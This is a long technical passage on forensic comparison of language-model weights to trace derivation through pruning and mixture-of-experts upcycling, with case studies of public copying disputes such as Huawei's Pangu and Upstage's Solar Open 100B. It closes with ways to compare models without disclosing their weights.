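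| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 32 | Llama-2 7B | 1–32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 24 | Llama-2 7B | 1–8, 10, 12, one unmatched, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |
| Minitron-4B-Depth | 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1–15, 32 |

Layer order can help identify the source of an unmatched layer. In Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, the unmatched layer lies between layers that came from layers 12 and 16 of the original model. If pruning preserved the order, the unmatched layer came from layer 13, 14 or 15, and the examiner can test those three with a more sensitive comparison.

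Matching can also show which parts of a layer survived pruning. Each MLP in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons, and each one in the 8B model has 14,336. In the first layer, the matched neurons are spread across the full range of 14,336 positions, so Meta didn't simply keep the first 8,192. For the 1B model, Zhang and Goldstein's map between the embeddings contains a line with a slope of about one half, as expected if pruning kept roughly every second channel. The p-value was 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸, which should be treated with the same caution as their other extreme values.

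Heavier pruning lowers some activation scores much more than others. Liu and colleagues removed half the parameters of Vicuna with four methods. One method removes whole channels and neurons, and the resulting model had a CKA of only 0.001 with the original but an FNF of 0.675. In Zhang and Goldstein's tests, some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are unrelated, had a CKA above 0.9. A single CKA score is therefore a poor way to tell whether one model derives from another when their shapes differ.

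A model can also inherit only some of the matrices in a layer. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines layers from Mistral 7B with layers of another design. Zhu and colleagues tested the matrices of its first layer separately. The p-values were between 10⁻¹⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁷⁹ for the query, value and down matrices, but 0.52 for the gate matrix and 0.72 for the up matrix. Testing only the up matrix would have suggested that the layer was independent.

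## Tracing dense models inside mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has several MLPs, called experts, in a layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers often build an MoE model from a dense model, which has a single MLP per layer, so an examiner may have to find the dense model's MLP within eight or more experts.

### Routers and experts

The router is a d × n matrix with one column for each of the n experts. Multiplying a token's normalised vector by it gives one score per expert. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into proportions with softmax, and adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions. In Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, each layer has eight experts, all standard MLPs, and uses two for each token (*Mixtral of Experts*, 2024). Other models apply softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, or replace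 softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. The training software described in NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) offers both functions.

Because the layer adds its experts' outputs, a copier can reorder the experts without changing the layer's output by reordering the router's columns to match. Eight experts can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, and the experts in 32 such layers in 40,320³², or about 2.4 × 10¹⁴⁷, ways. The neurons within each expert can also be reordered and rescaled, as in an ordinary gated MLP. Comparing every expert in one model with every expert in the same layer of another takes only 64 comparisons per layer, or 2,048 in total.

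With a softmax router, a copier can also add one vector to every column of the router matrix without changing the output. This gives 4,096 free parameters per layer in Mixtral. An examiner can remove them by subtracting the average column from each column. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* adds a special case for routers that select a single expert and apply softmax afterwards. The selected expert's share is then always 1, so multiplying the whole router matrix by a positive number has no effect.

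With sigmoid routing, adding the same constant to every expert's score can change the experts' shares. Two selected experts with scores of 0 and 1 have softmax shares of 0.27 and 0.73, which stay the same if both scores rise by 2. If the model instead divides each sigmoid value by their sum, the same rise changes the shares from 0.41 and 0.59 to 0.48 and 0.52.

A shared expert processes every token and has no router column, so a copier can't swap it with a routed expert. If a layer adds the outputs of two shared experts, they are equivalent to one wider MLP, and a copier can move neurons between them. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that DeepSeekMoE already stores its two shared experts as a single MLP.

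Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, also give each expert a load-balancing bias, which raises or lowers its score during selection but doesn't affect how much weight its output gets. A copier who reorders the experts has to reorder the biases to match, and can also add the same constant to every bias without changing which experts are selected. The biases are poor evidence of descent because training adjusts them according to how many tokens each expert receives.

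An expert's output matters only for the tokens the router sends it, so the copier can also give any weights to an expert that the router never selects.

### Sparse upcycling and its variants

*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method of copying a trained dense model's MLP into every expert, adding a new router and continuing training. The upcycled language and vision models clearly outperformed the dense originals after additional training that used about half as much compute as the original run. A later paper with the same short title, *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), notes that the 2022 method converted only half of the MLP layers. An examiner can compare the other half as in any dense model.

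All the experts compute the same function at first, then diverge because the router sends them different tokens. As with duplicated neurons, if training adds to each expert an unrelated change r times as long as the copied weights, an expert's similarity to the dense MLP is c = 1/√(1 + r²), and the similarity between two experts is c². Experts should therefore resemble their parent more than they resemble each other. In the models that *DeRS* (2025) examined, the trained experts stayed so close to the original MLP that the method stores one shared copy and a compressed difference for each expert.

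Experts that start as identical copies can be slow to specialise, so developers have tried to make them differ from the start. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One adds random noise to some of the copied weights. Another, Drop-Upcycling, gives randomly chosen neurons in each expert new random weights and leaves the others unchanged. Branch-Train-MiX first trains several copies of the dense model on different subjects, then uses their MLPs as the experts and averages the other weights.

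A developer can also split an MLP into smaller experts. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the outputs of the pieces add up to the original output. The pieces have no neurons in common, so comparing them with each other finds no matches, although every neuron still has a match in the parent. *DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines splitting with separate training. It trains four specialist models from one base and cuts each MLP in half, which gives eight experts. The first halves of two specialists' MLPs resemble each other, but the two halves of one specialist's MLP don't.

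The table gives cosine similarities at the start of MoE training, assuming that new random weights are as large as the old ones.

| How the experts start | Similarity to the dense MLP | Similarity between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | 1 | 1 |
| Noise as large as the weights, on half of the entries | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Half of the neurons reinitialised in each expert | 0.50, with half of the neurons identical | 0.25, with a quarter of the neurons identical |
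| One MLP split into four experts | each expert is identical to a different quarter | about 0 |
| Separately trained copies | c | about c² |

One score for a whole matrix can't always distinguish these methods. Adding noise √3 times as large as the weights to every entry gives similarities of 0.50 and 0.25, the same as reinitialising half of the neurons. Comparing neurons one by one distinguishes the two cases, because noise weakens every match while reinitialisation leaves half of them perfect.

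Shan and colleagues' method shows why an examiner should compare all three MLP matrices. Each routed expert starts with the parent's gate and up matrices, but experts in different groups get different parts of the singular value decomposition of the parent's down matrix. The down matrices of two experts from different groups have a similarity of about zero, even though their gate matrices start out identical.

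Combining these changes can remove most of the benefit of copying a trained model. Lou and colleagues upcycled Qwen3 1.7B with Drop-Upcycling and trained the result on 500 billion tokens. It averaged 50.2% on 15 benchmarks with full-sized experts but only 23.2% with split ones, barely above the 22.2% of an MoE model they trained from scratch.

### Comparing the parts in order

An examiner should start with the parts that upcycling changes least and use the results to interpret the experts:

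1. Compare the embeddings and attention weights with those of candidate parents. *OLMoE* (2024) observes that an upcycled model is tied to some of the dense model's design choices, so candidates with the same width are a sensible place to start. Undo any rotation of the residual stream found here before going on to the experts.
2. Match the neurons of each expert to those of the candidate's MLP in the same layer. Record how many neurons match as well as the average similarity.
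3. If a candidate is itself an MoE model, match its experts to the suspect's. The products GGᵀ and UD don't depend on neuron order, so they can pair the experts before any neuron matching.
4. Look for neurons that the suspect's experts have in common. This works even if nobody has published the dense parent.

For the third step, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* compares either similar products for ReLU experts or the centred router columns, then solves an assignment problem. In small image transformers with four experts, the orders chosen by both methods ranked on average between about second and fifth of the 24 possible orders, judged by the loss barrier after matching the neurons. The experts had separate random starting weights, so a successful matching of this kind is no evidence of descent, though the size of the scores still matters.

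Suppose an examiner compares four experts of a base MoE model with four in a suspect model and gets these average similarities between matched neurons:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Base 2 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Base 3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Base 4 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The largest entry in each of the four rows lies in a different column, so the best assignment pairs base experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 with suspect experts 2, 4, 1 and 3, respectively. The entries for these pairs add up to 3.17, compared with 1.28 when the experts are paired in their stored order.

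Experts from unrelated models would score far below the background of about 0.3, so both models probably started from the same dense model. If that were their only connection, all sixteen scores would be near 0.3. The four high scores suggest that the suspect came from the base MoE model, or that both came from another MoE model.

Base expert 4 needs a neuron-by-neuron comparison. If half of its neurons match at about 0.9 and the rest hardly match at all, someone probably reinitialised the rest. If nearly all of them match at about 0.5, further training is the more likely explanation.

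The router provides a second estimate of the experts' order. For example, suppose the residual stream has width 1, so that each router column is a single number. The base router is (1, 3, 4, 0) and the suspect's is (9, 6, 5, 8). Subtracting their averages, 2 and 7, gives (−1, 1, 2, −2) and (2, −1, −2, 1). Matching equal values gives the same expert pairing as the table.

Two random orderings of four experts have a 1 in 24 chance of agreeing, and two random orderings of eight have a 1 in 40,320 chance. These probabilities aren't valid p-values for independent models, though. Lo and colleagues found that experts with similar router columns also tend to have similar gate matrices, so the two matchings could agree without any inherited weights.

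In the fourth step, the similarity between the experts' common neurons falls faster than their similarity to the parent, as it does between duplicates in a widened model. If the experts still have the same neuron order, averaging their weights can recover some of the lost signal, because it preserves the common weights and partly cancels independent changes. The average of eight experts has a similarity of 1/√(1 + r²/8) to the parent, or about 0.59 if each expert has only 0.25. An examiner can therefore estimate an unreleased parent and compare the estimate with other models.

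### Mixtral and Mistral 7B

Mistral hasn't published how it trained Mixtral. *OLMoE* lists MiniCPM and Qwen2 as using upcycling, and Mixtral as "reportedly" using it. The obvious candidate parent is Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model, which has the same width, number of layers and MLP size.

Lo and colleagues compared the MLP matrices directly and found a similarity of about 0.6 between a Mixtral expert and Mistral 7B's MLP, and mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between two Mixtral experts. Both similarities tended to be lower in layers 22 to 30. Each matrix has about 59 million entries, so two unrelated matrices with independent entries would typically have a similarity of around 0.0001.

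These numbers also fit the expected pattern. If c is 0.6, two experts should have a similarity of c² = 0.36, which is inside the measured range. If the experts had started from a much later version of Mistral 7B, they would also share the changes in that version, and their similarity to each other would be higher than c². So the experts probably started from Mistral 7B or something close to it. The same formula predicts a similarity of about 0.9 between the average of the eight experts and Mistral 7B's MLP, which would be easy to check.

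The order of the neurons is equally informative. Lo and colleagues used an assignment solver to match one expert's neurons to another's. In Mixtral, the solver mostly kept the stored order, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and reordering raised the similarity by about 0.001. In DeepSeekMoE and xAI's Grok-1, which their developers trained from scratch, the correlation was close to zero, and the similarity between experts was about 0.01 even after reordering.

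Lo and colleagues call upcycling a conjecture, but nothing in independent training would put thousands of neurons in the same order. Their comparison lacks a useful control, an unrelated dense model. Llama 3 8B would be a good choice because its MLPs have the same shape as Mistral 7B's.

The experts' outputs would have been much less reliable evidence. On a short test sentence, Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs even though their weights had near-zero similarity.

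### The Qwen models and AWM's ten pairs

Zhang and Goldstein tested two of Alibaba's MoE models with MDIR. Comparing Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with the dense Qwen1.5 1.8B gave a p-value of at most 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. At a width of 2,048, this corresponds to a trace of about 1,300, or 63% of the maximum. The embeddings and attention weights matched along the diagonal, so nobody had reordered or selected channels before upcycling. MDIR also linked Qwen2-57B-A14B to Qwen2 7B. Both results agree with the documented history, but neither test used the expert weights.

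Zeng and colleagues included ten upcycled models in their test of AWM. The table shows how many standard deviations each of these models scored above the average for unrelated models. It also gives approximate percentages, converted from the scores Zeng and colleagues published for other models.

| Suspect model | Dense parent | Standard deviations | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six LLaMA-MoE v1 models | Llama-2 7B | 326–332 | 92–94% |
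| LLaMA-MoE v2 | Llama 3 8B | 332 | 93% |
| A fine-tune of Mixtral | Mistral 7B | 239 | 67% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen 1.8B | 173 | 49% |
| MiniCPM-MoE | MiniCPM 2B | 150 | 43% |

Even the lowest score is far above the 1.5% maximum for unrelated pairs. But seven of the ten pairs come from the LLaMA-MoE project, and three of those are fine-tunes of three others, with scores identical to two decimal places. The benchmark therefore covers only seven separate conversions, four of them from that project.

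### Adding a test of the experts

AWM uses only the embedding, query and key matrices. In Mixtral these contain about 0.8 billion of the model's 47 billion weights, while the experts contain about 45 billion. A high AWM score shows that a model inherited attention weights, but it doesn't show where most of its weights came from.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* describes experiments that replaced MLPs in pretrained transformers, including GPT-2, with randomly initialised experts and trained only the new layers. The embeddings, queries and keys stayed exactly the same, so a test of those parts would find a perfect match even though none of the experts' weights came from the original model. Such a model is only partly derived from the original, which matters to an examiner estimating how much training computation a developer reused.

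Testing the experts would also help when a copier has retrained or replaced the attention weights. Zhu and colleagues' robust test, which matches neurons twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, could compare each expert separately with the candidate's MLP. The examiner should feed both MLPs the same normalised vectors, using tokens that the router sends to that expert.

Comparing the experts could also settle some questions about which parent a developer used. Zeng and colleagues list Qwen 1.8B as the parent of Qwen1.5-MoE, but Zhang and Goldstein name Qwen1.5 1.8B. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR can't yet tell which of two related models is closer to a third. An examiner could match the experts' neurons to the MLPs of both candidates and see which match is closer. If a model was built from several specialists, the averaged attention weights would point only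 to their common base. Subtracting that base's MLP from each expert could show which specialist the expert came from.

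## Judging public accusations of model copying

A high similarity score needs more checking in a public dispute than in a benchmark. Researchers who benchmark a method know in advance which models are related, but in a dispute usually only the accused developer knows. The accuser has also often picked the two models because something about them already looked suspicious.

### Llama3-V and Miqu

In June 2024 a user reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that Llama3-V, a new model for text and images, copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Part of the evidence came from rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that MiniCPM's developers had used in training. Llama3-V could also read them, and its developers apologised and withdrew the model. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), the first version of the MDIR paper, counts this as a success for testing with hidden questions and answers. But outsiders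 can rarely use such a test, because they don't know what is in a developer's private training data.

Llama3-V's ability to read the inscriptions also did not show how it had learned to do so. A separate model trained on MiniCPM's answers might have learned to read them too, and comparing the weights could have distinguished that from copying.

Miqu appeared online in January 2024 as a quantised file. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it and that Mistral had trained it from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Miqu with Llama-2 70B agrees with that account. Quantisation doesn't hide such a link. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit file of Mistral 7B with the original weights and found a cosine similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

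In September 2024, the developer of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Outsiders subtracted its weights from those of known models and found that the developer's claims didn't hold up.

### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, claimed that Huawei had upcycled it from Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5-14B. They published as a group called HonestAGI, and their method is simple:

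1. In every layer, compute the standard deviation of all the entries of W_Q, and do the same for W_K, W_V and W_O. This gives four lists with one number per layer.
2. Subtract each list's mean and divide by the list's own standard deviation.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its lists to the other's length by linear interpolation.
4. Correlate each list with its counterpart in the other model.

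For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the queries, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models known to be related, and found that the curves of Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's fine-tune of it were almost identical. Qwen1.5-MoE's curves were close to its dense parent's, which is the most relevant check because it also involves upcycling. The MLP matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar curves too.

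Yoon and colleagues then went well beyond these numbers. They wrote that Huawei's technical report might contain fabrication and that the model's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, although a correlation between weights cannot establish what anyone knew.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab added that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The choice of chips doesn't show whether the model was copied, since a developer can load existing weights onto any hardware.

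The accusers also pointed to Huawei's code, which still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* quotes the lab as acknowledging that it had referenced other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. Open-source licences commonly require people who reuse code to keep such notices, so the line is evidence of shared code but adds little to a claim about weights.

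The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir object that the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

### What a correlation of 0.927 is worth

Any trend that two curves share raises their correlation, and the spread of a model's weights can change with depth for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 0.020, 0.022, 0.024 and 0.030 in one model, and 0.010, 0.013, 0.014 and 0.019 in another. The correlation is 0.99, although the two lists share only a rise that is steepest at the end.

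Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers. If the curves of unrelated models were independent lists of 48 numbers, nearly all their correlations would lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The actual background correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore suggest that many models follow similar trends, and that 0.927 is much less surprising than the usual formula for correlations implies.

The comparison models also had little variety. Of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues list, nine came from Alibaba and three were Llama 3.1 models or fine-tunes of them. The other two were Pangu and OLMoE. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and models of different sizes in one family can be independent of each other. So a similar training recipe may be enough to produce a correlation close to 0.927.

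Zeng and colleagues later tested the statistic on the pairs they had collected for AWM. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 45 of the 60 related pairs. That rate allows no false positives on this benchmark, so some unrelated pair must have scored at least as high as the 15 related pairs the statistic missed. It detected all ten ordinary fine-tunes, but only eight of ten upcycled models and three of ten models with long further training. If the accusation is right, Pangu belongs in both of these harder groups.

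On this benchmark, even a nearly perfect correlation is not far above the average for unrelated models. Reinforcement learning left the weights of ten models almost unchanged, yet their average score was only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated pairs, compared with 355 under AWM. If the mean for unrelated pairs were 0.5 and these ten pairs had correlations of about 1, Pangu's 0.927 would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above that mean. Chen and colleagues also found that the statistic gives high values for unrelated models.

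The statistic can also miss copies because rescaling changes it, although reordering doesn't. Someone copying a model can double W_V and halve W_O in every second layer, which leaves the outputs unchanged but turns both curves into zigzags. Dividing each list by its standard deviation doesn't undo this, because that removes a scaling factor only if it is the same in every layer. This example contradicts Yoon and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to linear projection.

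### A second test of Pangu

Much stronger evidence came in August 2025, when Zhang applied MDIR to the same two models. Their tokenizers differ but share 101,486 tokens, about two thirds of Pangu's vocabulary. The rotation fitted on these tokens had a trace of 3,862, which is 75% of the maximum of 5,120, Qwen2.5-14B's width. The bound on p already drops below 1 at a trace of about 278.

Zhang's other comparisons help interpret such a number. Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Zhang treats as a model and its further-trained successor, had a p-value that corresponds to a trace of about 71% of the maximum. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are unrelated, showed no significant match. Pangu's attention matrices also matched those of Qwen2.5-14B, and its shared experts matched Qwen's MLPs.

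Zhang reports a p-value of 10⁻³²²²³⁷³ but warns that numerical errors could make the true value much larger. Such errors matter little here, because even half the trace would be almost seven times the threshold. A shared random seed is also an unlikely explanation. The two models have different vocabularies and different kinds of layers, so the same seed would have filled most of their matrices with different numbers.

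Zhang classifies the case as obfuscation and describes the fitted matrices as dots on a nearly white background. A copy with its channels in their original order would show a diagonal line. If the dots really are scattered, someone reordered the channels, because ordinary training doesn't reorder them.

Zhang concluded from this that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, and pointed out that Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months earlier. The test can't show which model was copied. In their later MDIR paper, Zhang and Goldstein are more cautious and list Pangu as a model of unclear origin. Huawei has not admitted to any reuse. The published evidence still favours a common origin, but Zhang's measurement supports this much more strongly than the correlation that started the dispute. Both sets of weights are public, so another group could repeat the fit and check whether it predicts matrices that Zhang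 didn't use.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage, a Korean company, had openly built its earlier SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, but it described its next large model, Solar Open 100B, as trained from scratch. This mattered because the new model was the first result of a government project to develop independent Korean models, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*.

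In early January 2026, another Korean company, Sionic AI, argued that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of similar size. Its main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' normalisation gains.

That number sounds decisive, because unrelated weight matrices have a cosine similarity near zero. But they do so only because their entries are positive about as often as negative. Gains are nearly all positive, so two gain vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever their details. Take these two vectors of four gains:

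(0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2).

The gain vectors (0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2) have a dot product of 0.64 + 0.96 + 1.44 + 0.96 = 4, and each has a squared length of 4.16. Their cosine similarity is therefore 4/4.16, or 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every gain leaves (−0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2), whose dot product is zero. The gains are therefore uncorrelated, and the similarity of 0.96 comes entirely from their shared mean.

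In general, two long, unrelated vectors with mean μ and standard deviation s have a cosine similarity of about

μ² / (μ² + s²).

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this is again 0.96, and for 4,096 gains it varies by chance by only about 0.001. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.99. An accuser could therefore get Sionic AI's figure from two models that have nothing in common except gains that stay within about 10% of their average.

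Subtracting the means first solves most of this problem. Unrelated vectors of 4,096 gains then typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. The accuser still needs scores from other independent models. The accuser should also compare the same layers, since gains may change with depth similarly in many models.

Gains are poor evidence in any case, because a copier can change them at will and adjust the next matrices to compensate. Yoon and colleagues had left them out of their own fingerprint for this reason.

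Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the accusation on 2 January at a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion, asked for an apology and showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Kim accepted that a developer may borrow architectural ideas or the style of inference code, but said that reusing trained weights would not count as training from scratch.

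Sionic AI retracts much of the original argument in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It explains how the shared positive mean inflates the similarity, and accepts that the 0.99 similarity has to be judged against the values for other pairs of models.

The 0.99 figure is therefore not evidence of copying, but it doesn't prove independence either. Checkpoints are more useful than the final weights for deciding between the two. If Upstage had started from GLM-4.5-Air, the earliest checkpoint would resemble GLM most, and later ones less and less. If the model were independent, its attention and expert matrices would not match GLM's at any stage.

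Early loss values are weaker evidence. A model with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens its loss starts near ln 200,000, or 12.2. But a copied model with new random embeddings could also start with a high loss.

### Claims about distillation

Some accusations concern a model's outputs rather than its weights. The July 2026 claims against the Chinese company Moonshot, for example, were about distillation, which weight comparison can't detect.

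Moonshot's Kimi K2 has an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, but Zhang found no significant match between their weights using MDIR. This is evidence against ordinary reuse of DeepSeek's weights, though it doesn't rule out a copy with a rotated residual stream. Whose answers Moonshot used as training data is a separate question, which this comparison can't answer.

If the alleged teacher is a closed model, outsiders can't compare its weights. The accuser would need other evidence, such as records of accounts that sent very large numbers of queries, or unusual mistakes that appear in both models' answers. Even shared mistakes aren't conclusive, because both models may have learned them from the same web pages.

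### Controls a fair accusation needs

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their modelDNA tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. Together with the disputes over Pangu and Solar, their rules suggest what an accuser should do before publishing:

1. State exactly what the developer is supposed to have reused. Weights, code and outputs need different evidence.
2. Choose the statistic, the layers and the tokens before looking at the suspect. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the highest score among them will look impressive even if all twelve are independent.
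3. Compute the same statistic for independent models from many developers, with similar sizes and depths, and publish those scores next to the suspect's.
4. Test known copies that went through the same changes as the alleged one. A method that recognises light fine-tunes may fail after upcycling and trillions of tokens of further training.
5. Remove what most models have in common. For gains, this means subtracting the mean. For curves across layers, an accuser could subtract the average curve of independent models.
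6. Confirm the result with a test that matches individual channels or neurons, preferably in matrices that the first test didn't use.
7. Publish the code and the exact versions of the files, so that the accused developer and neutral researchers can repeat the calculation.

The wording of a finding also matters. modelDNA's reports describe weights as "statistically consistent with derivation" from a base model and make no accusations. The tool flags a contradiction only if a developer has made an explicit claim about a model's origin. It doesn't treat missing documentation as a contradiction, which is sensible because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, have no documented parent.

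A missing measurement shouldn't count for or against the accused either. If modelDNA can't compute one of its measures, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs. This protects developers from false accusations, but it also means that a "no match" result doesn't prove that a model is independent. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR 10.7B and Mistral 7B because they have different numbers of layers, even though SOLAR is publicly known to derive from Mistral.

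An accuser can also name the wrong parent. Many community models are merges, which average the weights of several fine-tunes, and such a model resembles every fine-tune of the same base. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions from a sample of the weights. Let y be the merged model's sampled weights, x₀ those of the common base and xᵢ those of each candidate parent. They look for the numbers βᵢ that make

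y − x₀ ≈ Σᵢ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

as accurate as possible. Subtracting x₀ matters because the parents are otherwise so alike, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, that the fit can't tell them apart. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

The fit can mislead if the true parent is missing from the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone, and the fit assigned it entirely to Monarch-7B when that model was on the list. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch-7B out, the fit gave one of the grandparents a weight of 0.44. An accuser who didn't have Monarch-7B could have mistaken this for evidence that the developer had mixed in the grandparent directly.

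## Comparing models without disclosing the weights

A developer or a state may refuse to share a model's weights, because anyone who holds them can copy the model. The developer can instead publish a fingerprint, run an agreed program on the weights inside secure hardware, or give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the weights is true without revealing them. Or both sides can let an outside inspector read the weights and report only the result.

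| Arrangement | What the developer reveals | What the examiner must trust | Main cost | Link to the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | the fingerprint | the developer | minutes of computing | none |
| Secure hardware | the result and a digest of the weights | the chip vendor | slower service, if the hardware also runs the model | the hardware signs each reply |
| Zero-knowledge proof | a digest, the result and the proof | the cryptography and its software | hours to prepare a large model | proofs for a sample of replies |
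| Third-party inspection | all the weights, but only to the inspector | the inspector | an ordinary comparison, plus security | rerunning a sample of replies |

### Publishing a fingerprint

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA for open models, but a developer could also run it privately and publish the resulting fingerprint. For each matrix, the tool hashes its role and layer number to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. Two models of the same shape are therefore sampled at the same positions, and the cosine similarity of the samples estimates that of the full matrices. With 524,288 sampled weights, the typical chance error is about 0.0014. The fingerprint also includes singular values and data on the gains, and takes up about 1.5 MB. For an open model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads at most 300 MB of a 15 GB file and finishes in about two minutes without a GPU.

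A fingerprint that samples weights at fixed positions is easy to disguise by reordering the neurons. If it stored the first two numbers of the two-neuron network used earlier, it would contain 1 and 3 before the swap, and 2 and −2 afterwards. The cosine similarity between these pairs is −0.45, although the networks compute the same function. Bin Adil and Aamir use the singular values to catch such copies, and treat matching spectra with low direct similarity as a warning sign. But the tool's fast mode computes the spectra from a band of 192 rows, and reordering can put different rows in the band, so only the spectrum of a whole matrix is guaranteed to stay exactly the same. Putting the model into canonical form before sampling would also undo a reordering, except near ties.

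*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a much smaller fingerprint. It reduces its invariant products to 512 numbers, which an image generator turns into a picture of a dog. Zeng, Wang and colleagues don't publish the products themselves because these could reveal the model's size and the distribution of its weights. In a test, 72 people matched the pictures of 51 derived models to those of 18 base models with 94.74% accuracy.

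Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model with only 512 bits. They average the difference between its hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, then record which side of each of 512 random planes this vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle θ differ in θ/180° of the bits, on average. The vector from a quantised Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the original's, an angle of about 11 degrees, so about 31 bits should differ. Unrelated models should differ in about 256. However, rotating or reordering the residual stream also rotates or reorders the vector, so a disguised copy would look unrelated.

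A small public fingerprint is also easier to optimise against. HuRef's fingerprint uses only the last two layers, so a copier could retrain those layers to change the picture and leave the rest of the model alone. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with a penalty on its similarity to the original, average benchmark accuracy fell from 62.5% to 40.3% by the time the cosine similarity had dropped to 0.971. This shows that changing the direction of all the weights damages the model, but not that changing 512 numbers would do as much damage. modelDNA samples more weights, but still only 3% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and a copier who knows the positions could concentrate on those.

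Xu and colleagues say a good fingerprint should be stealthy, meaning that outsiders can't find or suppress it. Publishing the method and its positions makes the fingerprint less stealthy. Changing the positions for every test would help, but it would make all stored fingerprints useless, so Bin Adil and Aamir keep the positions fixed in modelDNA.

A published fingerprint also doesn't show which model it came from. A dishonest developer could publish the fingerprint of an independent model while running a copy.

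### Committing to the weights

To prevent such a switch, the developer can publish a commitment, a short digest that fixes the weights before the test. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find other weights that match it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the weights. Hiding requires mixing in a secret random number, because otherwise anyone could hash public models and look for a match.

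*NanoZK* (2026) commits to a model with a Merkle root. The developer hashes each block of weights, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. To show later that a block belongs to the committed model, the developer supplies the hashes needed to recompute the path from that block to the root. For a million blocks, this takes about 20 hashes.

A commitment also makes small fingerprints safer, because the examiner can choose the tokens or sample positions at random after the developer has committed, when it is too late to optimise against them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the training data and weights, and auditors can later request proofs about any function of them. Each version of the model needs its own commitment.

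### Running the comparison in secure hardware

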